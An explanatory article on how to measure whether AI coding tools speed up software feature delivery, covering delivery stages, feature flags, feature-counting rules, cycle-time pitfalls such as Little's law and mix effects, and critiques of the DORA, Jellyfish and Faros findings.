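# Is AI making companies release features faster, and how to measure it

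## How a feature gets from an idea to its users

Software delivery is the work of turning a request for a new feature into something people can use, and writing code is one part of it. Since 2022, developers have had AI coding tools, which use large language models (the technology behind chatbots) to write and edit code, and the amount of code developers produce has risen sharply. This doesn't necessarily mean that their companies deliver features sooner or more often, because many people work on a feature before and after developers write its code, and it can wait for each of them.

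### One small feature, step by step

Suppose a company sells accounting software that runs in a web browser. Customers can read a monthly report on the screen, and some want to export it as a spreadsheet.

The request arrives as an email to the support desk, which creates a dated support ticket. A product manager, who decides what the developers build next, agrees that the idea is worth the effort and writes it up as an issue, an entry in a shared tracker that describes the task and collects discussion about it. Months can pass between the ticket and the issue, and many requests never get an issue.

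The product manager, a designer and a developer then design the feature. They decide which columns the file will contain, where the button goes, and what should happen when a report has 200,000 rows. They may leave a mock-up and a few comments on the issue, but quite often they decide in a meeting and leave no record.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the usual routine from here. A developer takes the issue and opens a branch, a separate line of the codebase where unfinished work doesn't affect anyone else's. Others can see little while the developer is coding, and the record begins with the first commit. A commit is a set of related changes that the developer saves, with a short description, in a version-control system (usually Git), which also stores the author, the time and every line that changed. The export feature might take one commit or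 fifteen, depending mostly on the developer's habits.

When the code seems ready, the developer opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the changes before they join the main codebase. A reviewer may point out that the export ignores access rights, and the developer then fixes this in further commits. The platform that hosts the code, such as GitHub, records when the pull request was opened and when each comment and approval was made. Testing overlaps with review. Automated tests run whenever new commits arrive and log a pass or a failure. A tester may also open an exported file by hand, find the dates in the wrong format and file a bug report. After the last approval, someone merges the pull request into the main branch and the platform records the time, but customers can't use the export feature yet.

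Deployment puts the changed code on the live servers. An operations engineer or an automated script does this, and a log records the version and the time. Release makes the export available to customers. The product manager usually makes that decision, and it leaves a record in the form of a changelog entry, a new help page, an announcement, or a changed setting. On GitHub, "release" has a narrower meaning, which is a packaged version of the program with a version number and a changelog. One release can contain twenty new features or a single corrected typo, which matters for any study that counts releases there.

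Records are most complete in the middle of this chain, from commit to deployment, because software timestamps those steps automatically. They are patchy at the two ends, where people decide what to build and when to release it to customers. This partly explains why so many studies of AI and software count commits and pull requests.

Coding is also a smaller part of the job than outsiders tend to assume. *Defining Productivity*, an online lesson on measuring programmers' work, cites a 2017 field study by Meyer that followed 20 developers for two weeks. Coding took roughly a quarter of their average working day, and meetings, email and coordination took most of the rest. On those figures, a tool that doubled coding speed would free about an eighth of the day. The study is small, and the proportions have probably shifted since AI tools arrived, but a large gain in coding speed can still lead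 to only a modest gain in delivery speed.

### Why deployment and release can be weeks apart

For many teams, deploying and releasing are the same act. *Feature Flags* (Shore and Warden, 2021) describes how they put a branch on the live system and users get everything in it. Anything the team wants to hold back stays on another branch. This stops working for teams that continually merge everyone's work into one main branch and deploy it often, because they have nowhere to put unfinished work. *Feature Flag* (Fowler, 2010) gives the typical case of a team that releases every two weeks and has to build a feature that will take three months. About six releases will go out with the feature half-built.

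Developers can deal with this by using a feature flag, which is a switch in the code. Where the program would show the new feature, the developer adds a condition that checks a setting. While the setting is off, the program behaves as before. For the export feature, one check around the "Export" button may be enough, since nobody can reach the export code without the button. Fowler advises guarding only the entry points to a feature. The company can then deploy the half-finished export code without customers noticing.

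Flags also let a team release a feature gradually. Hodgson (2017), in *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)*, tells the story of a team that rewrites an important algorithm in a town-planning game. Once the new version seems complete, the team turns it on in the live system for its own staff only. It then turns the algorithm on for a random 1% of users, called a "canary" group, and compares their engagement and revenue with everyone else's. When the figures look fine, the team turns it on for all users. The change therefore has at least three possible release dates, one for each group, and none of them appears in the deployment log.

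Finished features can wait for non-engineering reasons. Hodgson mentions an online shop that might hold back estimated shipping dates until they work for all its shipping partners, and features that wait for a marketing campaign. Shore and Warden point out that when staff can flip a flag without a new deployment, the decision to release moves from the programmers to the business side. Faster programming may then not bring the release date forward at all. Some code behind flags never reaches users, though it has commits, a pull request and a deployment like any other code. Flags also create a little extra activity, because someone should delete each one once the feature is stable, which means another pull request and deployment with nothing new for users.

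Fowler regards these flags as a last resort. He prefers that a team split the feature into small parts that are useful by themselves, or build everything except the visible entry point and add that last. A company that works in either of these ways can take release dates from its deployment log with some confidence, but one that relies on flags also needs the history of its flag settings.

### Four things that "faster" can mean

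Someone who claims that AI has made a company faster may have any of four quantities in mind.

"Faster" can mean more code per developer, measured in lines, commits or pull requests. These are activity measures, or counts of work done, and they are popular because version control records them automatically. It can also mean more features per month. This is throughput, the number of finished units per period, and measuring it requires a rule for what counts as one feature (roughly, a new ability that counts once, on the day its intended users can use it). A third meaning is less time per feature, or shorter cycle time. Cycle time is the elapsed time between a stated start and a stated end, so it depends heavily on which two points the company picks. A fourth is a higher release cadence, which means the company makes releases more often, whatever they contain. Release cadence is closely related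 to deployment frequency, one of four delivery metrics from DORA, a long-running research programme on software delivery now at Google. The two can differ a good deal because feature flags let a company deploy code before releasing it to users.

These quantities can move in different directions at once. Here is an invented team of five developers, before and after it adopts an AI coding tool:

| | Before | After |
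|---|---|---|
| Lines of code per developer per month | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Features delivered per month | 4 | 5 |
| Average time from start of coding to release | 1 month | 2 months |
| Releases per month | 2 | 1 |

Suppose AI makes features easier to start, so a team's developers keep ten under way instead of four. Reviewers and testers have sped up only a little, so work queues in front of them. The team now finishes five features a month, up from four, which means each feature spends an average of two months in the system instead of one. Each release also contains more changed code, so the testers ask for a month between releases instead of a fortnight. The manager can truthfully report that code output has doubled or that delivery is up by a quarter, but customers wait twice as long for a feature.

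A team that cuts the same work into smaller portions can double its release cadence without delivering anything extra. *Defining Productivity* argues more generally that the results of such studies depend heavily on how productivity is defined: AI tools look good when it is measured by tasks completed per hour, but their benefit is less clear when it is measured by business value delivered per quarter.

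### Three generations of AI coding tools

The steps a tool affects partly determine which of these quantities it can change. Demirer and colleagues group the tools into three generations by the steps they affect.

Autocomplete came first, with GitHub Copilot in June 2022, some months before ChatGPT. It suggests the next stretch of code as the developer types, based on the surrounding code or a comment in plain English. The developer still decides on every line, and the tool affects only the coding step. Chatbots followed, and by September 2023 Copilot and the code editor Cursor had built-in chat windows. Demirer and colleagues leave chat out of their scheme because people use it for many things besides code.

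Interactive agents arrived in early 2025. The developer describes a task, and the agent searches the codebase, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail, while the developer watches and approves the changes. Anthropic's Claude Code and the newer versions of Cursor work like this. The agent can also help with commits and pull requests, for example by summarising what changed, but the developer remains responsible for getting the result into the codebase.

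Autonomous agents can write code without a developer working alongside them. GitHub introduced one on May 19, 2025. A developer assigns it an issue, as they would to a colleague. The agent starts up on a cloud machine, finds the relevant code, edits it, runs tests and pushes commits to a draft pull request. The developer then gets a notification and can ask for revisions or merge. The issue for the spreadsheet export could go straight to such an agent and come back as a pull request without a person writing any of the code, but a developer would still have to review it.

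The difference between the two kinds of agent now depends more on how closely the developer supervises than on the product, since Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way. A company that announces it has "adopted Claude Code" therefore hasn't made clear which kind it is using.

In this scheme, none of the three generations is used for the release itself, which is a simplification but a reasonable one. *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, reports that among those who develop with AI, 67% used it to generate code in areas they knew, 61% to debug, and only 20% to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems.

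Surveys give very different estimates of how many developers use agents. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026, found that 90% used them at work weekly and 68% daily. JetBrains sells programming tools, including AI ones, but it set quotas by region and reweighted the answers to correct for an audience that knows its products. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) found much lower daily use in April 2026, at 37% of all respondents, up from 14% in 2025, and 40% of developers. Its question covered agents for any kind of work, and its respondents were a different group. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that respondents to Stack Overflow's annual survey choose to take part and come mainly through the site's own channels. The true level of daily use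 is therefore very uncertain, but there is little doubt that it has risen.

Developers and companies that use AI can also differ greatly in how much of their code it writes. In JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026), which draws on the same survey, developers estimated that, on average, agents had written about 47% of their previous month's work code, while they had written 38% with some AI help and 27% entirely by hand. (The shares add up to more than 100% because respondents picked ranges and JetBrains averaged the midpoints.) Around 22% of developers had agents write more than 80% of their code, while a similar share still wrote most of theirs by hand.

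Developers report that agents write about half of the code that professionals produce. It is still unclear how much of that code reaches users, and whether companies with these tools deliver more features per month, deliver each one in less time, or release more often than they would have without them. It is also unclear what to measure to find out.

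## Counting delivered features

The most direct way to tell whether a company delivers more features than it used to is to list the ones it has delivered. Each entry describes one feature in a sentence and gives the day its intended users could first use it. Throughput is the number of entries per month. No tool records features automatically, so somebody has to decide what belongs on the list, and those decisions can easily change the result. The company should write down its rules for what to include before anyone looks at the numbers.

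### What belongs on the list

Here is a month of changes at the invented accounting company, with a ruling on each:

| Change | Date | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can export a monthly report as a spreadsheet | March 3 | Yes |
| Exported dates appear in the right format | March 9 | No, a fix |
| Customers can choose which columns to export | March 12 | No, part of the export feature |
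| Reports run on a new database | March 16 | No, internal work |
| 1% of customers see a new dashboard | March 19 | Not yet, an experiment |
| The program emails reminders about unpaid invoices | March 23 | Yes, with a note that the company withdrew it on April 14 |

The total for March is two. The basic test is whether a change lets its intended users do something they couldn't do before. A fix doesn't count, because it only restores an ability the company had already promised. Internal work usually doesn't count either, although the new database would if it let customers open reports that used to be too large. The intended users can be the company's own staff, so a new refund screen for the support desk is a feature.

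The column chooser is the hardest case in the table because it is plainly something new. But if it counted separately, a team could turn one feature into five by releasing it in pieces. One workable rule is to count everything that serves the same request within three months as a single feature, starting from the day users could first do the basic task. Three months is arbitrary, but it matters that the company applies the same window before and after it adopts AI.

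An experiment counts as a delivered feature once the company releases it to everyone it is meant for. A dashboard that does badly in a test with 1% of customers and goes no further never counts. If the company later withdraws a feature, it still counts in the month it was released, but the company notes the withdrawal so that it can report totals with and without withdrawn features. Older features have had more time to fail, so a fair comparison between months subtracts only features withdrawn within a set period after release, such as 90 days, and leaves out the most recent 90 days.

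Fixes and internal work should have separate lists. A company that spends a quarter replacing its database will deliver fewer features, which looks like a slowdown to anyone who sees only the feature list. If there are too many tickets to sort by hand, a language model can sort them first. Chen and Stratton, in *Does AI Assistance Mean Engineers Are Doing Less Coding Work?*, had a model label a 1% sample of about 17 million issues from Jira, a widely used tracker, and then trained a smaller model on those labels to sort the rest. Their twelve categories include feature development, bugs, refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) and administrative work. A person would still have to go through the tickets in the feature category, because many will cover only part of a feature.

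Neither the developers whose speed is being measured nor the manager who bought the AI tool should decide alone which changes count as features. A product manager and someone from customer support could classify the changes separately and then settle their disagreements. They should classify changes from the old and new months together, in shuffled order, since people's idea of a feature can shift over a year or two.

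Monthly feature counts are small, so they vary a lot by chance. If features arrive more or less independently, a company that averages 12 a month will often release 9 or 15. Even six months of counts before and after a company adopts AI is little data. A rise from 72 features to 84 is a 17% gain, but chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in three.

### Where the entries come from, and how the sources drift

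The list of delivered features has to start from existing records, because nobody can reconstruct two years of features from memory. But the arrival of AI can change what one entry in those records means.

Release notes are probably the best starting point, because they are dated and written for users. But they tend to leave out minor features and group others together. If a company starts using a language model to draft its notes from merged pull requests, they may include small changes that used to be left out, which would make the notes longer even if the company delivers no more than before.

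Resolved tickets are plentiful and have dates, but a ticket may cover much less than a feature, and AI can make tickets smaller still. *Faster than the Team, Faster than the Customer* (2026) describes how product owners at the software company XITASO have AI tools turn their rough notes into backlog items with acceptance criteria and cases to check. In a backlog written this way, a report export feature that used to be one ticket might become four, covering the basic export, empty reports, very large reports and access rights. Atlassian, which makes Jira, interviewed 15 of its own engineers who merge a lot of pull requests. They stressed keeping each change small and limited to one purpose, which they found even more useful with AI. At a company that opens a ticket for every pull request, the ticket count will rise as this habit spreads.

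Tickets can also close twice. Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) uses two years of data from 22,000 developers to compare each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. The share of tickets that teams reopened was 12.6% higher in the high-use quarters. A reopened ticket should count once, on the date it finally closed.

An epic is a group of tickets that make up a larger piece of work, often a whole feature, so completed epics come closer to what users would recognise. Faros found that epics completed per developer rose by 66.2% with high AI use, while tasks completed per developer rose by 33.7%. Faros takes this as a sign that teams are completing larger bodies of work. But if every task belonged to an epic, each epic would contain about 20% fewer tasks on average, so teams could just as well have begun to open smaller epics. Epics could also get larger.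 A team that used to open an epic for the export feature may now open one for "better reporting", because the larger job has become manageable. Its epic count would then fall even though it delivers more.

Version releases are easy to count, and Demirer and colleagues use them as a measure of final output on GitHub, which has too many projects for anyone to read all the changelogs. A single company can read its own, so it has less reason to rely on a count that treats a release fixing a typo the same as one adding twenty features. In the tenth of Faros' data that includes deployments, teams deployed 11.7% less often with high AI use, even though epics per developer rose across the wider dataset. Counting deployments and counting epics could therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same company.

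Story points are the least reliable of these sources. *Agile Story-Point Estimation* (2026) defines a story point as a number for the overall effort and complexity of a task. Each team sets its own scale, usually by comparing new tasks with old ones. Suppose a team used to give the export feature 5 points, and AI has halved the effort. If the team still gives such a feature 5 points, its monthly total will rise with its output. If it now gives 2 or 3, the total can stay flat while the number of features doubles. Teams may not notice which they are doing.

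Points are hard to interpret afterwards, as a study of three teams at a large consulting firm shows. *Impacts of Generative AI on Agile Teams' Productivity* (Tomaz, Guenes and colleagues, 2026) compares periods before and after the teams received GitHub Copilot and an in-house GPT tool in 2024. In the one project with consistent membership, completed points rose 59%, from 281 to 447. The number of committed lines hardly changed across the study, and the researchers conclude that developers delivered more value per line. They may be right, but planned points rose from 447 to 1,155, so the share of them completed fell from 63% to 39%. People had evidently changed how they planned or scored their work, and giving the same tasks more points would also have raised completed points with no extra code. The researchers report significance tests for planned and remaining points, but not for completed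 ones, and acknowledge that the teams may simply have got better at their projects over the 13 months.

### Correcting for size

Shore (2026), in *Measuring AI's Impact on Delivery Speed*, rejects counts of features, stories or points because these have no standard size, and prefers to compare the time a task takes with an earlier estimate. The objection is strong for comparisons between companies but weaker within one company, where large and small features roughly balance out over many months. The count misleads if the average feature size changes around the time the company adopts AI, which is quite likely, so the company should check for it.

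The quickest check is to sort features into fixed size classes, each with a written description and two or three past features as examples. This takes a minute or two per feature. Suppose a small feature counts as 1, a medium one as 3 and a large one as 8. Before AI, the company delivered 4 small, 6 medium and 2 large features in a month. Afterwards it delivered 10 small, 4 medium and 1 large. The plain count rose from 12 to 15, but the weighted total fell from 38 to 30. The result depends on the weights, which are arbitrary. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the total would have fallen only from 22 to 21. The average size of features within a class can also change without affecting the total, especially in the top class, which has no upper limit.

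A more careful method is blind rating, in which engineers judge the size of each feature without knowing when the team built it or whether AI helped. *Will AI Replace Software Engineers* (Denisov-Blanch, 2025) describes a similar Stanford project for code, in which experts rate commits for complexity, maintainability and the time they would take to write. According to a summary of one of Denisov-Blanch's talks by the conference organizer AI Engineer (2025), panels of 10 to 15 engineers agreed with one another but were too slow and expensive to use on every commit. The group therefore trained a model to imitate them, and Denisov-Blanch reports a correlation above 0.85 between the model's ratings and the experts'. Such a model estimates what experts would think of the code, not its value to the business, as AI Engineer (2025) notes in a summary of another of his talks.

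A company can do this on a smaller scale with feature descriptions instead of code. Two years at 12 features a month makes 288 features, and three engineers who each spend three minutes on every feature will need about 43 hours. Someone should first rewrite the descriptions to a similar length, because a long one written by AI may make its feature seem bigger. Blinding is never complete, because engineers recognise features they built. They may also judge a job to be small because AI has made it easy, so they should rate how much a feature lets users do, compared with a few reference features, rather than how much work it took.

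Functional size measurement replaces these impressions with counting rules. *ACEM* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate the cost of software built by AI agents, describes the oldest version, function points, as a measure of the transactions and groups of data visible to the user, regardless of the underlying technology. COSMIC, a later version, assigns one point to each movement of data into or out of the program, or to or from storage. The spreadsheet export gets four points whether its code takes 50 lines or 500, with one point each for receiving the customer's request, reading the report from storage, sending out the file, and sending an error message if there is no file to send.

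*ACEM* criticises the established models for assuming that the effort in software is human work. This is a serious problem when predicting costs from function points, but less of one when comparing how much functionality users received before and after AI adoption. Counting also requires training and a precise description of every feature, which many companies don't have for older work, and the points are a poor measure of difficulty or usefulness. A much better search ranking may score almost nothing because it moves hardly any new data, while twenty routine forms score highly.

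Predicted effort, the newest approach, uses a language model to predict how long each piece of work would take an engineer without AI. Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1,000 Jira tickets from open-source projects with known completion times. The rank correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.44, where 1 means every ticket is in the right order. The developers' own estimates reached 0.50, but they knew the codebase, while the model saw only each ticket's title and description. The model also overestimated short tasks and underestimated long ones, so if a team moves from a few large tickets to many small ones, the total predicted effort will rise even if the amount of work stays the same.

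Models estimate the size of work better when they have more information. *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, describes a model that reads the full record of each Devin session and estimates how long the work would have taken the user. About half its estimates were within a factor of two of the users' own. Individual errors partly cancel in a large total, though the users' total was still 1.4 times the model's. A steady bias like this wouldn't spoil a comparison over time if the company scored old and new work with the same version of the model and the same kind of information. Old work has no agent sessions to read, so in practice the company would have to score both from tickets.

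Predicted effort has a deeper problem that better predictions won't solve. It counts a nice-to-have tool that would have taken a week by hand as a week of work, even if nobody would have spent a week on it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, used a similar method on the work of seven of its own technical staff in *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026). For one staff member, 3.5 of 8 pull requests were work that they wouldn't have done without AI, and these made up about 47% of the predicted hours. METR had only 34 human estimates to check the method against, and typical errors were a factor of two to three.

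Predicting effort for every feature is feasible, but size classes plus a blind rating of a random sample are probably better for most companies. If the plain count and the size-corrected count move in opposite directions, the company should publish both.

### More releases, or fewer engineers, with the same features

A feature list also exposes two common ways for a company to look faster while delivering the same amount. Here is a company with 24 engineers, and two changes it could make:

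| | Before | Smaller, more frequent releases | Fewer engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releases per month | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Features per release | 6 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Features per month | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Engineers | 24 | 24 | 16 |
| Features per engineer per month | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

In the middle column, the company releases four times as often, but each release contains a quarter as many features, so customers still get 12 features a month. They do get each feature a little sooner. With two evenly spaced releases a month, a finished feature waits about a week on average for the next one, and with eight it waits about two days. That is a one-off gain of five or six days per feature, but most people who hear a company announce "four times as many releases" will think the improvement is much larger.

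In the last column, the company has cut a third of its engineers and still delivers 12 features a month, so features per engineer have risen by 50%. If delivery had fallen to 10 features a month, features per engineer would still have risen by 25%, to 0.625. Producing the same software with fewer people may be a real productivity gain, which the owners will care about, but customers don't get features any sooner. The company may also not sustain 12 features a month, because some features released just after a cut were nearly finished before it.

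The ratio also depends on who counts as an engineer. A designer who now builds small features with an AI agent raises the number of features but not the number of engineers. Reports of features per engineer should therefore also give both numbers.

### Jellyfish's comparison of epics

Jellyfish, which sells software for measuring engineering teams, has used a ratio of this kind to compare more than 700 companies with about 200,000 engineers between them. *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?*, by Jellyfish's head of research, Arcolano, analyses 13 weeks of data, from November 2025 to January 2026. It divides the companies into four groups by the share of their engineers who used AI coding tools on three or more days a week: under 25%, 25 to 50%, 50 to 75%, and over 75%.

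The number of epics shipped per 100 engineers increased with AI adoption and was 56% higher in the top group than in the bottom one. Effort per epic, in person-months, was 25% lower. Arcolano compared the number of tasks per epic to check whether heavy users of AI had smaller epics, and the median was six in all four groups.

This control rules out the simplest explanation, that the top group splits its work into epics with fewer tasks. But the tasks themselves could still be smaller, and AI may well make them smaller, for the reasons above. Six small tasks count the same as six large ones in this comparison. A blind rating of a few hundred epics from the top and bottom groups would be a much better test.

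If 100 engineers at high-adoption companies ship 56% more epics and spend 25% less effort on each, they spend about 17% more effort on epics in total (1.56 × 0.75 = 1.17). This estimate is rough because group averages don't multiply exactly, but it suggests that part of the difference in epics shipped comes from engineers spending more of their time on epics, or recording more of their time as epic work, rather than completing each one faster.

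The comparison is also cross-sectional, meaning it looks at different companies over the same period. Companies where most engineers use AI several days a week may be younger, have newer codebases or employ stronger engineers, and they could have shipped more epics per engineer before they had AI tools. The steady rise across the groups is some evidence for an effect of AI, but a company that moves from the bottom group to the top shouldn't expect to gain 56%.

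Jellyfish has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells tools that track AI's impact and help companies increase adoption. However, it has also publicised a preliminary study by Chen and Stratton, based on Jellyfish customers' data, that found faster coding but no significant increase in features shipped.

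## Timing delivery from request to release

A company that delivers 12 features a month could be taking three weeks or a year to deliver each one. To find out how long its customers wait, it has to time individual features from a chosen start event to a chosen stop event. Different choices can give very different durations for the same feature, and AI tools can change when some of these events happen.

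### Where each clock starts and stops

Take the accounting company's spreadsheet export. A customer asked for it on November 10, and the product manager opened an issue on January 12. A developer made the first commit on February 9 and opened a pull request on February 12. A colleague merged it on February 17, a script deployed the code behind a feature flag on February 18, and customers got the "Export" button on March 3. The company can time this in at least five ways:

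| Measure | Start | Stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request time | Opening of the pull request | Merge | 5 days |
| Cycle time to merge | First commit | Merge | 8 days |
| Lead time for changes | First commit | Deployment | 9 days |
| Cycle time to release | First commit | Release | 22 days |
| Request-to-release time | Customer's request | Release | 113 days |

Measuring only from first commit to merge leaves out the 91 days before anyone wrote code and the 14 days after the merge before customers could use the result. Suppose AI halves the time from first commit to merge, from eight days to four. The company can truthfully report a 50% drop in cycle time, but the customer's wait has fallen only from 113 days to 109, or by less than 4%.

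The company should probably report both the time from request to release and the time from issue to release. The first is what customers experience, but it includes months when the product manager may have had good reasons to put other work first. The second, 50 days here, covers the period after the company decided to build the feature.

The first commit is a less reliable starting point for measuring cycle time once developers use AI. A developer working with an interactive agent may let it edit files all day and commit once at the end, so the clock starts late. An autonomous agent may push its first commit minutes after someone assigns it an issue, and the draft may then wait a week for review, so the clock starts early. Either pattern changes the measurement even if customers get the feature on the same day as before.

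DORA measures lead time for changes and deployment frequency. In *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey defines lead time as the time a change takes to go from "committed to version control" to deployed in production (the live system). The definition doesn't specify which commit to count from, so a team that starts from the merge into the main branch would report one day for the export instead of nine.

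Deployment frequency is the number of deployments over a stated period, or the time from one deployment to the next. It doesn't measure how long a feature takes, and a team that deploys every day can still take a year to deliver one. Emergency fixes count as deployments too, so a team that breaks its live system more often may deploy more often.

### Why faster coding can lengthen the wait

Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961, connects the time items take to the number in progress:

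average time in the system = items in progress ÷ throughput

Suppose a team has 30 pull requests open on a typical day and its reviewers merge 10 a day. Over 100 working days, the open pull requests spend a total of 3,000 days waiting. The reviewers merge 1,000 pull requests in that time, so each one waits 3 days on average. Little's law gives the same answer, since 30 ÷ 10 = 3.

Little's law holds in a steady state, when about as many items leave as arrive and the number in progress stays roughly level. Pull requests closed without merging count as departures too. The law gives only the average time in progress, so some pull requests could still wait for weeks.

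Now suppose the developers start to use agents and open 12 pull requests a day, while the reviewers still merge 10. The queue grows by two a day, and after 20 working days it reaches 70. The team is no longer in a steady state, but if reviewers take pull requests in order, a new one has 70 ahead of it and will wait about 7 days.

The team's own figures will understate this wait. A pull request that merges on day 20 arrived around day 14, when the queue was shorter, and has waited just under 6 days. The average wait for everything merged during the 20 days is about 4.2 days. A manager who reads that average at the end of the month will greatly underestimate how long a new pull request will wait. The manager may also hear that developers are opening 20% more pull requests, although the team has merged exactly as many as before.

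If the reviewers then speed up to 12 merges a day, the queue stays at 70 pull requests. The wait levels off at just under 6 days, almost twice what it was before the developers started using agents. To get the queue back down to 30, the reviewers would have to merge 14 a day for another 20 working days. The developers could also open fewer pull requests until the reviewers catch up.

Little's law can also help check other people's claims. If a company finishes 50% more features a month with the same number in progress, its average cycle time must have fallen by a third. If its cycle time hasn't changed, it must have 50% more features in progress. A company that reports throughput and cycle time should therefore also be able to report the number of features in progress, which should roughly equal throughput multiplied by cycle time.

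Some evidence suggests that queues are growing in practice. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) draws on more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs from August 2026. The number of runs on feature branches on a typical day had risen 40% since the first quarter, while most teams weren't shipping any faster. Confident Commit is the newsletter of CircleCI, which sells the service that runs these tests. One branch can trigger many runs, so 40% more runs needn't mean 40% more unfinished features. The newsletter also describes more reliable builds and quicker repairs over the same months, so broken code alone is less likely to explain why teams aren't shipping faster. Code review is an obvious possible cause, and *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that teams in a JetBrains study describe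 pressure on review.

### Medians, slow features and unfinished work

Delivery times are usually lopsided. Most features might take a few weeks while a handful take most of a year, and those few can raise the average considerably. The median, the time within which half the features finish, better describes a typical feature. But the median would stay the same if the slowest features took twice as long, so the company should also report an upper percentile. An 85th percentile of 90 days means that 85% of features took 90 days or less. With 12 features a month, this figure depends on the slowest two or three, so the company should calculate it over a quarter or longer.

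The calculation should include unfinished features, because the quick ones finish first and counting only those makes a company look faster than it is. Suppose a company starts 20 features in January and checks on them in mid-April. It has released 12, with a median time of 18 days, and the other eight have been open for more than 70 days. The median for all 20 is 31 days, halfway between the 10th and 11th quickest, which took 29 and 33 days.

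This problem is worst just after a company adopts an AI tool. Three months later, the only finished features that developers built entirely with the tool are those that took less than three months. Features from before adoption have had years to finish, so the slow ones are counted too, and the tool appears to speed up delivery even if it has no effect.

When open features have very different ages, an analyst can estimate release times with the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times while some patients are still alive. A simpler measure is the share of features released within 60 days of their issues being opened. The company calculates it for each month's issues once they are all at least 60 days old. Abandoned features should stay in the calculation as unreleased, because otherwise the company could improve its figures by closing its oldest issues.

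Harvey advises teams to apply DORA's measures to one application at a time. A mobile app and a mainframe system are released so differently that combining their figures can mislead. He also warns that a target such as "every application must deploy several times a day" encourages teams to game the number.

### How trivial changes lower the median

AI makes some kinds of work much easier than others, and this can change the mix of items that a company finishes. Suppose every trivial change, such as a reworded error message, takes one day, and every feature takes 25. After the company gives its developers agents, they make five times as many trivial changes:

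| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial changes per quarter, 1 day each | 24 | 120 |
| Features per quarter, 25 days each | 36 | 36 |
| Median time, all items | 25 days | 1 day |
| Average time, all items | 15.4 days | 6.5 days |
| 90th percentile, all items | 25 days | 25 days |

The median has fallen by 96%, but customers wait exactly as long for a feature as before. Trivial changes have gone from a minority of finished items to a majority, so the middle item is now a trivial change. The 90th percentile still reflects the wait for features here, but it wouldn't if the company made 400 trivial changes a quarter, because features would then be less than a tenth of the total.

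A company can correct for this by timing features, fixes and internal work separately, and by splitting features by size where there are enough of them. If it needs a single figure, it can hold the mix of work constant. Before AI, 40% of items were trivial changes and 60% were features. Applying those shares to the new times gives an average of 15.4 days, correctly showing no change. Demographers make a similar adjustment for age when they compare death rates between countries.

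A higher median delivery time after AI adoption doesn't prove that AI failed to speed up delivery, because the mix of work can also shift toward larger features. If agents take over the small jobs and developers use the time for ambitious features they would previously have turned down, the median may rise even though every comparable feature arrives sooner.

### DORA's findings on AI and delivery speed

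The best-known results on AI and delivery speed come from DORA's surveys. In 2024, when AI tools were mostly autocomplete and chat, DORA estimated that a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with 1.5% less throughput and 7.2% more instability, its term for deployments that go wrong or are made only to fix earlier ones.

A year later, the link between AI adoption and throughput had turned positive. DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on a survey of nearly 5,000 technology professionals, conducted between June 13 and July 21, 2025, and more than 100 hours of interviews. The analyst firm RedMonk (2025) notes that 90% of respondents used AI at work, for a median of two hours a day. Among people with similar traits, environments and processes, those who had adopted AI more tended to report higher throughput, but still more instability.

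The improvement is small. DORA plots its 2025 estimates without printing the numbers, on a scale that ends at 0.2 standard deviations. Each estimate is the difference in an outcome between two people one standard deviation apart in AI adoption, roughly the gap between an average adopter and one at the 84th percentile. Even an effect of 0.2 would move a respondent only from the middle of the throughput ranking to about the 58th percentile. Harvey, who leads DORA, told the trade publication TechTarget that it was "not a huge improvement" but definitely an improvement.

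DORA thinks the reversal happened because people, teams and tools adapted over the year, which is plausible. But the reversal is hard to interpret as a trend, because the two surveys report effects in different units and DORA designed a new measure of AI adoption for 2025. That measure combines how much people rely on AI, how often they turn to it when they have a task, and how much they trust its output. People whose teams work smoothly may find AI output easier to trust, which would produce a link between measured adoption and throughput even if AI hadn't sped anything up.

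#### What DORA means by throughput

Since 2024, throughput in DORA's reports has combined lead time for changes, deployment frequency and the time a team takes to recover from a failed deployment (Harvey, 2026, *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*). It doesn't count features or other finished units per month, and a team can score higher by repairing failures faster without delivering anything sooner.

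Throughput doesn't measure how good the product is. DORA sorted its 2025 respondents into seven groups, and two of them, together 22% of respondents, combined low throughput with strong product results.

DORA's *Survey Questions* lists six ranges from which respondents choose their lead time, including "between one day and one week" and "between one week and one month". A team that cuts its lead time from 25 days to 8 would give the same answer both times, while one that goes from 8 days to 6 would move to a faster range. In 2025, about 56% of respondents chose a range under a week and 13% chose one to six months.

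The question on frequency asks how often "your organization" deploys code to production or releases it to end users. A company that uses feature flags may deploy daily and release monthly, and its employees have to guess which to report. About 45% of respondents answered at least once a week, but there is no way to tell how many of them meant releases.

#### What a survey like this can establish

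DORA's respondents estimate these times from memory, and the same person answers the questions about AI and about delivery. People who feel good about their work may answer both more favourably. The survey also compares an individual's AI adoption with the delivery speed of an application that may have a hundred other people working on it. One person's habits can't have much effect on how often a large organisation deploys, so individual adoption is probably a proxy for the whole team's habits.

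The data are also cross-sectional, like Jellyfish's. Each respondent answered once, so DORA can't measure whether anyone sped up after adopting AI, and teams with good automated tests and quick deployments may find AI easier to adopt. DORA adjusts for the differences it considers important. It describes its 2025 results as comparisons and avoids the word "effects" for most of them. It also acknowledges that it would learn more about how adoption develops by following the same people over time.

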